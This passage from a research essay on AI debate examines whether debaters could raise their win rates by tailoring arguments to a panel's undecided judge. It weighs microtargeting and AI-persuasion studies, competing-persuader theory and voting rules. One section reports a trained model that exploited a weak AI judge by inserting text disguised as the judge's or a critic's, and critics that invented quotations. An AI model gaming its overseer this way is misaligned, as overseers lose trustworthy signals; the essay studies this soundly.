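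A majority verdict also gives a debater a weaker training signal than individual ratings, because it combines the reactions of several judges. Meeting the same judges repeatedly could partly make up for this. A pool of 21 judges can form 1,330 different panels of three, but a debater that could recognise the judges would have to learn only 21 sets of habits.

### Keeping the judges unknown

Organisers can make the pivotal judge harder to identify by keeping the panel anonymous. The debater then can't connect the judges with their past votes, but it can still learn from their questions. With AI judges, the organisers would have to keep secret which models they used.

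Drawing the judges after the debate has ended hides much more from the debater, which can't respond to their questions, look up their records or know whether the panel has an undecided member. It may still know what kinds of people are in the pool. Suppose a large pool contains equal numbers of judges with leanings of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the organisers draw three at random. About three panels in ten will have no undecided judge. Even so, 58% of the gain from a general argument comes from its effect on undecided judges, compared with 69% when the debater faces one judge of each kind. An argument that moves only undecided judges would have to push them 1.72 times as hard as the general argument to match its gain, compared with 1.44 times with one judge of each kind. Late drawing therefore prevents the debater from targeting a particular judge but leaves it some reason to write for undecided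 judges as a group.

It also means the judges can't question the debaters. The organisers could appoint someone without a vote to ask questions, but that person might not ask about the points that trouble the judges.

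## Does a tailored argument beat the best general one?

A debater that has found the middle judge still needs an argument that persuades her more than the one it would have used anyway. Several of the figures so far are based on the assumption that a targeted argument is twice as persuasive to her. In experiments, mostly with political messages, estimates for targeted arguments range from about a fifth less persuasive to twice as persuasive.

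### What to compare a tailored message with

A tailored argument should be compared with the debater's best general argument, because that is what the debater gives up by tailoring. Many claims for microtargeting rest on easier comparisons, with no message or with a message picked at random. An untailored message might also beat no message, and a tailored message may beat a random one simply because it is more persuasive to everyone. Jacobs-Harukawa's matched advertisements against Joe Biden did better than a random pick from the same set of five, but showing everyone the strongest of the five might have done so too.

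Other researchers compare a tailored message with one that suits the reader badly. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* covers four studies of political advertisements matched to readers' personalities. In its simulation of 100,000 readers, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match took another 2,490 past the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale, or 2.5%. Replacing the worst match with the best took another 11,405 past it. Neither figure measures what a campaign would gain over showing everyone its best advertisement. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, points out that persuasiveness varied far more between the advertisements in this research than it did with personalisation.

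Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, compared personality-targeted advertisements with non-targeted ones. The targeted ones were more persuasive, even when a pop-up warned readers about the targeting. But a non-targeted advertisement isn't necessarily the best general one available.

### Advertisements matched to people by pretesting

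Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) made the comparison a debater needs in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. MIT News reports that more than 23,000 people took part in the first phase. Some read only basic information about a policy, while the others each watched one video advertisement about it. One set of advertisements supported the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration reform, and the other opposed a universal basic income. According to Druckman, the 26 messages used different approaches, such as appeals to values or to expert opinion.

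The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on the results to predict which advertisement would work best on which people. In the second phase, they randomly assigned more than 5,000 new participants to a control group or one of three strategies. Under the first, people saw a random advertisement. Under the second, everyone saw the advertisement that had performed best overall in the first phase. Under the third, the model chose an advertisement for each person based on one to four traits, such as age, party or moral values.

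Averaged over the two issues, the targeted advertisements had about 1.7 times the effect of the best single advertisement and three times the effect of a random one. The best single advertisement was therefore about 1.8 times as effective as a random one. If a random advertisement moved people by one percentage point, the best one would move them by 1.8 points and a targeted one by three. A campaign that compared targeted advertisements only with a random one would attribute a two-point gain to targeting, but 0.8 of those points would come from pretesting, which requires no knowledge of individuals.

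The 70% advantage from targeting adds 1.4 percentage points if the best general advertisement moves people by two points, and 4.2 if it moves them by six. Campaign advertisements usually change voting intentions by only one or two points, even in surveys, so targeting them would add about one point.

The advantage also came mainly from one issue. According to a summary of the paper by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the targeted advertisements on immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best single one. If the best single advertisements on the two issues were about equally strong, the targeted advertisements on basic income were less than 1.4 times as persuasive as the best single one. That is just short of the break-even factor of 1.44 for the panel with leanings of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

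Using several traits worked no better than using one. This helps a debater that may know little about a judge beyond the party she supports, but the result may not hold everywhere. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* compares tailored messages with the best uniform message for persuading people to buy efficient light bulbs. Targeting improved average energy intensity (lower is better) from 1.88 to 1.84 when it used the twenty most useful facts about each consumer, but only from 1.87 to 1.86 when it used ten. Even an improvement of 0.01 can cut energy use by more than half a percent, so these gains are not trivial, but they depend on knowing a lot about each consumer.

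In their second study, Tappin and colleagues used the model to decide which issue to raise with each person, choosing among professionally made videos that all pushed opinion to the left. This did slightly worse than showing everyone the single best video, though it beat showing videos without pretesting. A debater's situation is closer to the first study, because the debater can't change the subject from closing a factory to immigration but can choose whether to argue for closure on the grounds of pollution or public spending.

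### Messages that GPT-4 wrote for one reader

Tappin and colleagues chose from messages that already existed. A language model can write a new one for each reader, which is closer to what a debater would do. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested this on 8,587 people. They gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about a reader, such as age, religion and party, and told it to write a persuasive message of about 200 words on the spot without making the tailoring obvious. Other participants saw an untargeted message, which GPT-4 wrote without these facts, or one tailored to traits they didn't have.

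The table gives the shift in agreement, in percentage points, compared with people who saw no persuasive message.

| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Untargeted | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

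The tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than the untargeted ones on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23), and significantly worse on China and NATO. The p-value for the average implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better. The tailored messages would have had to do 2.7 points better to reach the break-even factor of 1.44, so this experiment is fairly strong evidence against an advantage that large, at least when GPT-4 tailors messages using demographic facts.

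Giving GPT-4 more traits of the reader didn't help either. Each additional trait changed the effect by 0.13 points, which isn't distinguishable from zero, and no trait was more useful than another. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest case for a policy may depend on the policy rather than on the reader. They also suspect that GPT-4 misjudged what different groups believe, or reduced each group to its most common view and so wrote stereotyped messages.

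The last column of the table matters more for a debate than for a campaign, because judges who aren't the target read the tailored argument too. Messages tailored to a different type of reader still moved people about half as much as untargeted ones. By contrast, the appeals to Latinos or union members in Hersh and Schaffner's surveys reduced a candidate's support outside the group. But even on the people they were written for, tailored messages had only 0.78 times the effect of untargeted ones. That is well below even the 1.22 needed to break even on the 0.9/0.5/0.1 panel when the outer judges are moved half as much.

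In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree with their critics that one model and one way of prompting it can't show that AI personalisation is ineffective, and they say they expect other experiments to find an advantage. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result to theirs from two further studies of controversial American issues. Neither customised messages nor ones that drew people into an exchange were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

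### Personalisation in conversation

The best-known result in favour of AI personalisation comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), in which 820 people each debated another person or GPT-4 live. Some opponents had personal information about the player they were debating. The researchers collected 150 debates for each combination of opponent type and access to personal information, and measured how far players came to agree with their opponents.

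When GPT-4 had personal information about the person it was debating, it raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.7% compared with a human opponent who had none (95% confidence interval 26.3% to 161.4%). Without that information, the increase was 21.3%, which could be due to chance. The same information did not make human opponents more persuasive, and the people they debated may even have moved further from their position.

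The 81.7% figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it combines the benefit of personalisation with GPT-4's general skill. Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal information isolates the effect of personalisation. The odds were about 1.5 times as high with the information as without it (1.817 / 1.213). That is still a large effect, but the estimate is very uncertain with 150 debates per group.

Hackenburg and Tappin, whose earlier studies had pointed in different directions, then worked together on a far larger test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the models in three ways. They told the model how strongly the participant agreed with the statement and why. They also fine-tuned it on conversations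 that included this information and nine personal facts, such as age and party. Finally, they trained a second model on such data to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

In the pooled results for all three methods, personalisation increased the effect by 0.43 percentage points (0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any study added more than one point. The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points, so personalised conversations were only about 5% more persuasive than the others. The table compares this with other changes the researchers tested or estimated.

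| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.4 |
| Picking the best of several replies, with leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training the model with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Picking the best of several replies, with open models | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
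| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

All the other changes would strengthen a debater's general argument. The number of checkable claims seems to matter most. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so the gain from personalisation was about the same as from one or two more claims. But some of the claims were wrong, and when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to supply information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

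Moral reframing means putting a case in terms of the listener's own values. Druckman cites a well-known success by Feinberg and Willer, who made conservatives more supportive of environmental laws by writing about purity. He also cites a failure by Severson and Coleman, who tried religious and economic arguments about climate change. In the 2025 conversations, models told to use moral reframing did worse than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

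### How persuasive AI is without tailoring

The stronger a general argument is, the harder it is for a tailored one to beat it. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings from their 2025 experiments, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Personalisation was one of those settings, but their other results suggest it would account for very little of the effect.

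Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled people. In text conversations about British policy, ordinary members of the public moved their partners by 4.7 points. The best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants moved theirs by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI did 4.6 points better than the debaters. Debaters who returned for a second study, after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, reached 9.7 points but were still 4.1 behind AI. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations to Save the Children.

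The researchers told the AI to provide information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025. Its lead came largely from writing more. In the first study, it averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers restricted it to about 51 words and made it reply at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It lost 4.2 points under these limits, about ten times what personalisation had added in the earlier experiments.

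The AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, so its advantage didn't depend on an unusual audience. Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Many of those opponents were probably closer to the middle than a judge with a leaning of 0.1. Still, a general argument gains most from judges who can be moved, and this result casts doubt on the idea that the outer judges on a panel are nearly immovable. But nobody argued the other side in these conversations, so the figures describe consultancy better than debate.

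### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments gave the persuader different information. Tappin and colleagues had the reactions of more than 23,000 people to advertisements on just two issues, so their model could learn which argument about immigration worked on which people. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, GPT-4 had only a list of traits and had to predict what would convince someone with those traits.

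One model in the 2025 conversations had learned from reactions, and personalisation still added less than a point, so learning from reactions isn't enough by itself. But that model learned from about 56,000 conversations on 707 issues, or about 80 per issue. It could learn what kind of reply tends to persuade older people, for example, but not which argument about a particular policy persuades them. A debater that meets a new question each time is in much the same position. If it can test drafts on copies of AI judges, it could collect evidence about the specific question, as Tappin and colleagues did.

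The format probably matters too. In a conversation, the listener's replies show what she finds unconvincing, and any competent persuader can respond to that without a profile of her. This could explain why personal data added so little to conversations that were already much more persuasive than written messages. It can't explain Hackenburg and Margetts's result, because their readers saw a single message and couldn't reply. It also makes the large effect in the live debates harder to explain, since GPT-4 could respond to its opponent with or without a profile.

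Chance may account for part of that effect. An experiment with 150 debates per group can detect only a large benefit, so if the true benefit is small, a significant result will exaggerate it. The 2025 estimate deserves more weight because its sample is more than ninety times as large. The debates also differed in that their players had to argue against GPT-4, whereas most people in the other experiments, like judges in an AI debate, had no side to defend.

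The personalisation experiments used models from May 2025 or earlier. The 2026 conversations included newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but were used to compare them with human persuaders, not to measure what personal data would add. Newer models might be better at working out what would convince a particular judge, but they might also write better general arguments, in which case the ratio between the two could stay the same.

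### What these ratios would be worth on a panel

A general argument with a push of 0.35 moves an undecided judge by 8.7 points, close to the 9.4-point average in the 2025 conversations. It gives the debater a 60.2% chance of winning on the 0.9/0.5/0.1 panel. The table shows how many percentage points the debater would gain or lose by using a targeted argument instead, if the measured ratios applied to the middle judge. The three right-hand columns differ in how much of the general argument's effect on the outer judges the targeted argument keeps.

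| Source of the ratio | Effect relative to the general message | Keeps none | Keeps half | Keeps all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 messages written from personal traits | 0.78 | −4.6 | −3.1 | −1.5 |
| Personalised AI conversations | 1.05 | −2.8 | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| Pretested advertisements, both issues | 1.7 | +1.6 | +3.2 | +4.7 |
| Pretested advertisements, immigration | 2 or more | At least +3.6 | At least +5.1 | At least +6.6 |

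The odds reported for the live debates leave out whatever effect the human opponents had. If those opponents were about as persuasive as the ordinary members of the public in the 2026 conversations, personal information roughly doubled GPT-4's total effect, which would put the live debates near the bottom row.

A targeted argument needs to be 3 times as effective as the best general one when all three judges are undecided, or when the debater has to guess which judge is in the middle. None of these experiments found an advantage close to that. Tappin and colleagues found a ratio of 3, but only when comparing targeting with a random advertisement.

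The comparison is rough because the campaign in these experiments could send each person a different message, whereas judges usually share a transcript. A debater needs to know how the best argument for the middle judge affects the other two. The ratio of 1.7 doesn't measure this, because it is an average over people who each saw the advertisement chosen for them. Hackenburg and Margetts's wrongly tailored messages suggest that the argument may keep about half of the general argument's effect on the other two judges, but for messages about NATO the share was only about a tenth. Druckman expects less backlash from the pretesting method, because an advertisement can suit a group without mentioning it.

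The experiments also measured agreement on a scale rather than votes, and averaged it over all participants rather than only the undecided. A message that raises average agreement by six points might change few verdicts if most of the increase comes from people who already agreed.

A debater can combine a general case with a passage aimed at the middle judge. In the 2026 conversations, unrestricted AI used nearly six times as many words per message as restricted AI but was only about 1.4 times as persuasive. If length matters equally little in a debate, a debater with three turns could make its general case in two and lose only about 8% of the effect. On the 0.9/0.5/0.1 panel, the third turn would then have to move the middle judge by about one more point to make up for the loss, or by about four if persuasion grew in proportion to length. The 8% estimate relies on a curve drawn through two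 results, and the restricted AI also replied more slowly, so the true loss could lie anywhere between these two cases. Either way, a targeted passage is easier to justify than a whole targeted argument, provided that it gives the middle judge a reason she hasn't already heard.

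## Does the opposing debater cancel the gain?

In most of the experiments so far, nobody argued against the persuader. In a debate, the opponent can also study the panel, find the undecided judge and write for her. Supporters of debate can therefore argue that the format itself limits targeting. If two equally skilled debaters target the same judge from opposite sides, her view should end up about where it started.

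This works only if the debaters can persuade that judge equally well whichever answer they defend. Two copies of one model are equally skilled, but one may have better arguments for that judge. If the undecided judge in the factory debate worries mostly about jobs, the side for keeping the factory open has an obvious argument to offer her, and the other side doesn't.

### What equal efforts cancel

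Suppose each debater facing the 0.9/0.5/0.1 panel can choose between two arguments. The general one pushes each of the three judges by 0.35, and the targeted one pushes only the middle judge, by 0.7. If opposing pushes subtract from each other, the debater's chance of winning is as follows.

| | Opponent argues generally | Opponent targets the middle judge |
|---|---|---|
| Debater argues generally | 50% | 46.2% |
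| Debater targets the middle judge | 53.8% | 50% |

When both debaters target the middle judge, neither wins more often than before. But whatever the opponent does, switching to the targeted argument raises a debater's chance of winning by 3.8 points, slightly more than the 3.6 points it was worth with no opponent. Training that rewards winning would therefore still favour targeting.

Having an opponent doesn't make a weak targeted argument more useful. In the personalised AI conversations described earlier, tailoring made the message only about 1.05 times as effective. A debater who targeted the middle judge with an argument of that strength would win 47.2% of the time against an opponent who argued generally, so neither side would have a reason to target.

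The debaters' efforts don't cancel when one has better material for the middle judge. If both target her but one pushes her by 0.7 and the other by only 0.35, the first wins 57.1% of the time. Over many questions, each debater might have the better material equally often and so win half the debates. But on every question, targeting would still have raised the chance of winning by about seven percentage points for whichever answer suited the middle judge. A researcher who looked only at the debaters' overall win rates would miss this.

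Complete cancellation would also defeat the purpose of debate, because the judge would vote as she would have without the debate. For debate to work, the effects of flattery and rhetorical tricks should cancel while the effect of evidence remains.

### When a second persuader reveals more

The prosecutor example from the theory of Bayesian persuasion illustrates how an opponent can remove a persuader's advantage. The prosecutor designed an investigation that incriminated 60% of defendants, and the judge convicted them all, although half of those convicted were innocent. Suppose a defence lawyer can order a further test that reveals for certain whether a defendant is guilty. The lawyer will order it for every incriminated defendant, since an untested one is sure to be convicted and a tested one has an even chance of going free. Convictions then fall to 30%, the true rate of guilt, so the prosecutor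 gains nothing from the design of the investigation.

The lawyer can do this because a persuader can add information but can't make the judge forget what the other side has revealed. But the lawyer must have access to a decisive test. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can either increase or reduce the information revealed. It identifies the condition under which competitors always reveal at least as much as they would if they planned together. Roughly, each persuader must be able to supply, alone, any information that the others have left out.

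The opposing debater often can't cancel the gain. It may face a claim about a factory's accounts that only someone with the accounts could refute, or it may have no time left to answer. It also can't refute an appeal to a judge's vanity by producing another fact.

People in a laboratory experiment behaved broadly as the theory predicts. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* compared a game with one sender to a game with two rivals who revealed information publicly, one after the other. Together, the two rivals revealed more than the single sender did, and the first rival made less use of the noisy signals that a single sender relies on.

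Rivals of unequal strength might respond differently. *Competition in Information Disclosure* models several senders who each reveal information about their own proposal and compete for one receiver's choice. In this model, a sender who faces a stronger opponent discloses more aggressively, accepting a greater risk of bad news for a better chance of good news. In a debate, the side with the weaker case for the middle judge might similarly take more risks, which could narrow the gap between the two sides but wouldn't necessarily close it.

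Political scientists have run a related test with competing frames, which are different ways of presenting the same issue. They asked adults and college students about plans to manage urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the frames' influence but didn't eliminate it, and a frame's quality mattered more than how often people saw it. So if one debater has a better argument for the judge in the middle, giving both debaters the same number of turns isn't enough to make their efforts cancel out.

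### Televised election debates

Debates between candidates for president or prime minister are a natural test of opposed persuasion because both candidates want the votes of undecided viewers. In *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, Le Pennec and Pons (2019) collected surveys from 62 elections in ten countries, with 253,000 observations, and studied the effect of 56 televised debates in 31 of those elections.

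The surveys asked people how they intended to vote and then, after the election, how they had voted. If a debate permanently changed minds, people interviewed just after it should have been more likely to vote as they had said they would than people interviewed just before it. Le Pennec and Pons found no such increase, and their estimate rules out one of more than half a percentage point. They also found no effect among people who reported watching, in close races, or after the first debate of a campaign.

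Between 17% and 29% of voters settled on their final choice in the last two months of these campaigns, but the average debate accounted for at most 3% of the rise in consistency between voters' intentions and their final votes. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, reanalysed the findings with a method that needs weaker assumptions about how people who saw a debate differ from those who didn't. Even their upper bounds on the debates' persuasive effect are modest.

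This could mean that the candidates' efforts cancelled, but the data rule out one kind of cancelling, in which a debate wins some voters for one candidate and a similar number for the other. The measure counts changes of intention in either direction, so it would have included those voters. The efforts could still have cancelled within each voter's mind, since a voter whom both candidates persuaded equally would show no change. But a voter who paid no attention to either candidate would also show no change, and the surveys can't distinguish the two.

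Televised debates are also a poor guide to how a panel would vote right after reading a transcript. Le Pennec and Pons describe an experiment by Fridkin and colleagues in which 145 people watched the final American presidential debate of 2004 in a laboratory. Watching it had large effects on their immediate opinions of the candidates. In their own study, Le Pennec and Pons found no effect on voting intentions one to three days after a debate, and they conclude that any influence fades quickly.

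They also cite experiments in poorer democracies, where debates between parliamentary candidates changed a substantial number of votes. Voters there had little other information about the candidates. The candidates' efforts evidently didn't cancel out, even though they faced each other on the same stage. Debaters' efforts may also not cancel out before a panel that knows little about the question.

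### An advantage for one side only

Liu and colleagues measured how much one debater can gain from rhetoric while the other argues plainly. They ran 68 versions of debates about four detective stories, giving each technique sometimes to the debater accusing the true culprit and sometimes to the debater accusing an innocent suspect. The 8.6-point shift favoured the side that used the technique, whether that side was right or wrong.

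The experiment measures what happens when the opponent doesn't adapt. Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttals answered the original speeches, not the ones the judges read. In the versions that tested extra length, the rewritten side also got an additional supporting reason, which the opponent had no chance to answer. Those versions had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points. However, the differences between the four techniques could easily be due to chance, and none of the four was statistically significant alone.

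No version gave both debaters the same technique, so the experiment doesn't test whether equal efforts cancel. The argument that they do depends on the statistical model's assumption that a technique has the same effect on the log-odds whichever side uses it. That assumption may be wrong. For example, jargon might help a debater who accuses an innocent suspect more than it helps the opponent, since the accuser has less evidence to present.

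The researchers also changed the speeches in the same way for every judge, to exploit biases that most people share. On a panel of three independent judges who are each equally likely to vote either way, the number of judges a technique affects matters a great deal.

| Shift in each affected judge | Verdict shifts if one judge is affected | Verdict shifts if all three are affected |
|---|---|---|
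| 2.9 points (lower end of the 95% confidence interval) | 1.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 8.6 points (estimate) | 4.3 points | 12.8 points |
| 14.2 points (upper end of the 95% confidence interval) | 7.1 points | 20.7 points |

If only one judge responds, the debater's chance of winning changes by half of her shift, since her pivot probability is 0.5. If all three respond, his chance of winning rises from 50% to 62.8%. To gain as much from one judge, he would have to move her by almost 26 points.

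Participants who noticed the technique seem to have resisted it. After voting, 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a biased style. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the rest. Each side used the techniques equally often, so if a technique had no effect, people would choose the side using it about half the time. An opponent who pointed out the technique might therefore remove most of its advantage. But some participants may have called a side biased because they had already rejected its case when they voted.

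Speaking order may be another advantage that equal effort doesn't cancel. Judges were right 63% of the time when the advocate of the true culprit spoke first and 41% when that advocate spoke second, so they chose the first speaker about 61% of the time overall. That is a larger advantage than the rhetoric gave. However, each advocate spoke in the same position in every version of a story, and there were only four stories, so the first speakers may just have had the stronger cases. Running every debate twice, with the order reversed the second time, would separate the two explanations.

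### How a second adviser changes the judges' response

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compared debate with consultancy by having 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim, and in others a single copy acted as a consultant, arguing for the right answer in half of those sessions. The judges could question the AI in both formats.

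| Judges' prior views | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy | Debate's lead in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Mainstream and sceptical judges improved by almost the same amount during the debates, 6.9 and 7.0 points. The last column shows a much larger advantage for debate among mainstream judges (the 4.7-point figure for sceptics could also be due to chance) because a lone adviser made them less accurate and made sceptical judges more accurate. The two groups therefore responded differently mainly when nobody argued the other side.

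Debate protected judges from misleading arguments better than the headline figures suggest. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, about 60% of the mainstream judges who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. In debates, where someone always argued for the wrong answer, only about 13% of the mainstream judges who started out right switched. The opponent prevented most of the harm that an unopposed consultant could do, and the judges still became more accurate overall. This fits the hope that opposing debaters will cancel out misleading arguments but not good evidence.

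The results for unsure judges matter most for targeting. Among judges who started with the right answer but were at most 40% confident, 40.7% switched to the wrong answer after consultancy and 11.8% after debate. Among those who were at least 70% confident, the figures were 26.7% and 13.1%. Unsure judges were therefore easier to mislead than confident ones when a lone adviser argued, but not when an opposing debater was present.

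After a debate, 61.5% of the unsure judges who had started with the wrong answer moved to the right one, compared with 33.3% of the confident ones. These percentages are rough because they could come from as few as 30 debates with unsure judges. If they hold up, targeting an undecided judge would help the debater who defends the right answer more than the one who defends the wrong answer, at least on questions of fact.

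The debaters in this study argued from evidence and had no training in winning over particular judges. An opponent able to counter an ordinary language model might do less well against one that had learned, over thousands of debates, which appeals work.

### Debaters that learn together

Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent still protects the judge after long training. For comparison, they trained a model to solve mathematics problems with no critic, rewarding it for persuading a weaker AI judge that its answers were right. The model soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting text into its solutions that was made to look as if it came from the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, it did this in about 90% of cases. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse.

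A solver that trained alongside a critic didn't develop these habits. The judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers.

The protection depended on keeping the two sides balanced, which the researchers did partly by limiting the length of the critic's replies. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn along with the solver gave results no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, so adding an opponent doesn't always reduce exploitation.

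A weak judge makes this more likely. The researchers weakened theirs by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. When the solver could reply to the critic, it was nearly as accurate as a solver that had the normal judge and could not reply. But its replies were full of bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. The two sides' tricks may have partly cancelled out, but the researchers would not have chosen to train either habit.

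The two roles also differed in difficulty. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong, learned only slowly. The researchers think persuading a judge of a correct answer is much harder than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. If so, two copies of the same model can have unequal chances simply because one has to defend an answer and the other only has to attack it. The chances are more equal when each debater must defend an answer, as in most debate experiments.

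All of this concerns mathematics, where a critic can point to a wrong line. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones. If a debater in a dispute about values appeals to the middle judge's concern for jobs, the opponent may have no error to expose. The opponent can then only make a rival appeal, and may not have one that persuades her.

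A steady win rate doesn't prove that the debaters have stopped changing, since both may be learning new tactics at the same speed. The researchers therefore tested each debater against earlier and later versions of its opponent, and found that both improved at first and then levelled off. Researchers could use the same method to look for targeting before a panel, by training one debater with information about the judges and another without it, then having them debate each other. On the 0.9/0.5/0.1 panel, a debater who targets the middle judge would beat an otherwise equal opponent 53.8% of the time, and researchers would need about 1,300 debates to have a good chance of detecting so small an advantage.

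## How the voting rule and the make-up of the panel change the target

The figures so far assume that two votes out of three win, but the debate's organisers choose both the voting rule and the judges. A different rule can make another judge the best target. If all the judges are copies of one AI model, the debater may have no particular judge to target, because whatever persuades one copy will probably persuade the rest.

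### Unanimity and supermajorities

Suppose the debater needs all three votes on the panel with leanings of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A judge's vote then decides the verdict only if both of the others vote for the debater. The chance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the middle judge and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the most opposed judge. Multiplying this chance by *p*(1 − *p*), as before, gives the gain per unit of push on each judge.

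| Rule | Chance of winning at the start | Gain from the judge at 0.9 | Gain from the judge at 0.5 | Gain from the judge at 0.1 | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50% | 0.045 | 0.205 | 0.045 | 1.44 |
| Unanimity | 4.5% | 0.0045 | 0.0225 | 0.0405 | 1.67 |
| Average of the leanings, or one judge drawn at random | 50% | 0.030 | 0.083 | 0.030 | 1.72 |

When a panel must be unanimous, the best target is the most opposed judge, assuming judges vote independently and equal effort produces equal pushes. The debater's chance of winning, *V*, is the product of all the judges' leanings, so a judge with leaning *p* has a pivot probability of *V* ÷ *p*. The gain per unit of push on that judge is therefore *V* × (1 − *p*), which is largest for the judge least likely to vote for the debater.

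The gains are small in percentage points. A general argument with a push of 0.35 raises the debater's chance of a unanimous verdict from 4.5% to 7.4%. An argument that pushes only the most opposed judge, but twice as hard, raises it to 8.2%. The same argument aimed at the middle judge raises it to only 6.0%, so a debater that kept targeting that judge would do worse than one that wrote for all the judges.

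Organisers might welcome this change of target when the question is about values. A debater arguing to close the factory would have to answer the judge who most fears job losses, instead of ignoring her. But unanimity also gives the most stubborn or most mistaken judge a veto. The opposing debater needs to keep only one vote, and on this panel it starts with a 95.5% chance of doing so. If both sides needed all three votes, 91% of panels would reach no verdict.

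A supermajority is a milder version of the same rule. The earlier five-judge panel had leanings of 0.95, 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05. If the debater needs four votes instead of three, the gain per unit of push on the middle judge falls from 0.188 to 0.030. The best target becomes the judge at 0.10, with a gain of 0.039, because the debater needs the vote of at least one judge who leans the other way, and she is easier to move than the judge at 0.05. Alonso and Câmara's voters may prefer a supermajority because it forces the persuader to tell them more, but in a debate it also lets the other side win with two votes.

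The higher threshold therefore favours whichever answer wins by default, which can be deliberate. *When Consensus Acquits* describes a rule in the Mishnah, the ancient code of Jewish law, under which a majority of one could acquit a defendant but a conviction needed a majority of two. In disputes about money, a majority of one decided the case either way. A similar rule would suit a debate in which one mistake is much worse than the other, such as wrongly declaring a factory safe. It makes less sense when there is no good reason to treat either answer as the default.

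### Averaging the judges or drawing one at random

The organisers could instead have all three judges vote and pick one vote at random as the verdict. The debater's chance of winning is then the average of the three leanings. Each judge counts for a third, however the others vote, so the gain from pushing the middle judge falls from 0.205 to 0.25 ÷ 3 = 0.083. She is still the best target because she is the easiest to move. But a targeted argument that pushes her twice as hard as the general one now beats it by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 3.6 under majority rule.

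Drawing one vote at random doesn't always protect an undecided judge. On the panel with leanings of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, she seldom decides a majority verdict, so the gain from pushing her is only 0.045. Under a random draw, the gain nearly doubles to 0.083. A random draw also loses the extra accuracy that a panel can provide. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 78.4% of the time, but a randomly drawn vote is right only 70% of the time.

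Averaging the judges' probabilities has the same effect on the debater's incentives, provided the average itself is the result, as when a training algorithm uses it as a reward. If the organisers instead declare a winner whenever the average passes one half, the debater again has a threshold to cross. If three judges report 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is one half, so a small change by any of them would decide the verdict.

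### Weighting votes by confidence

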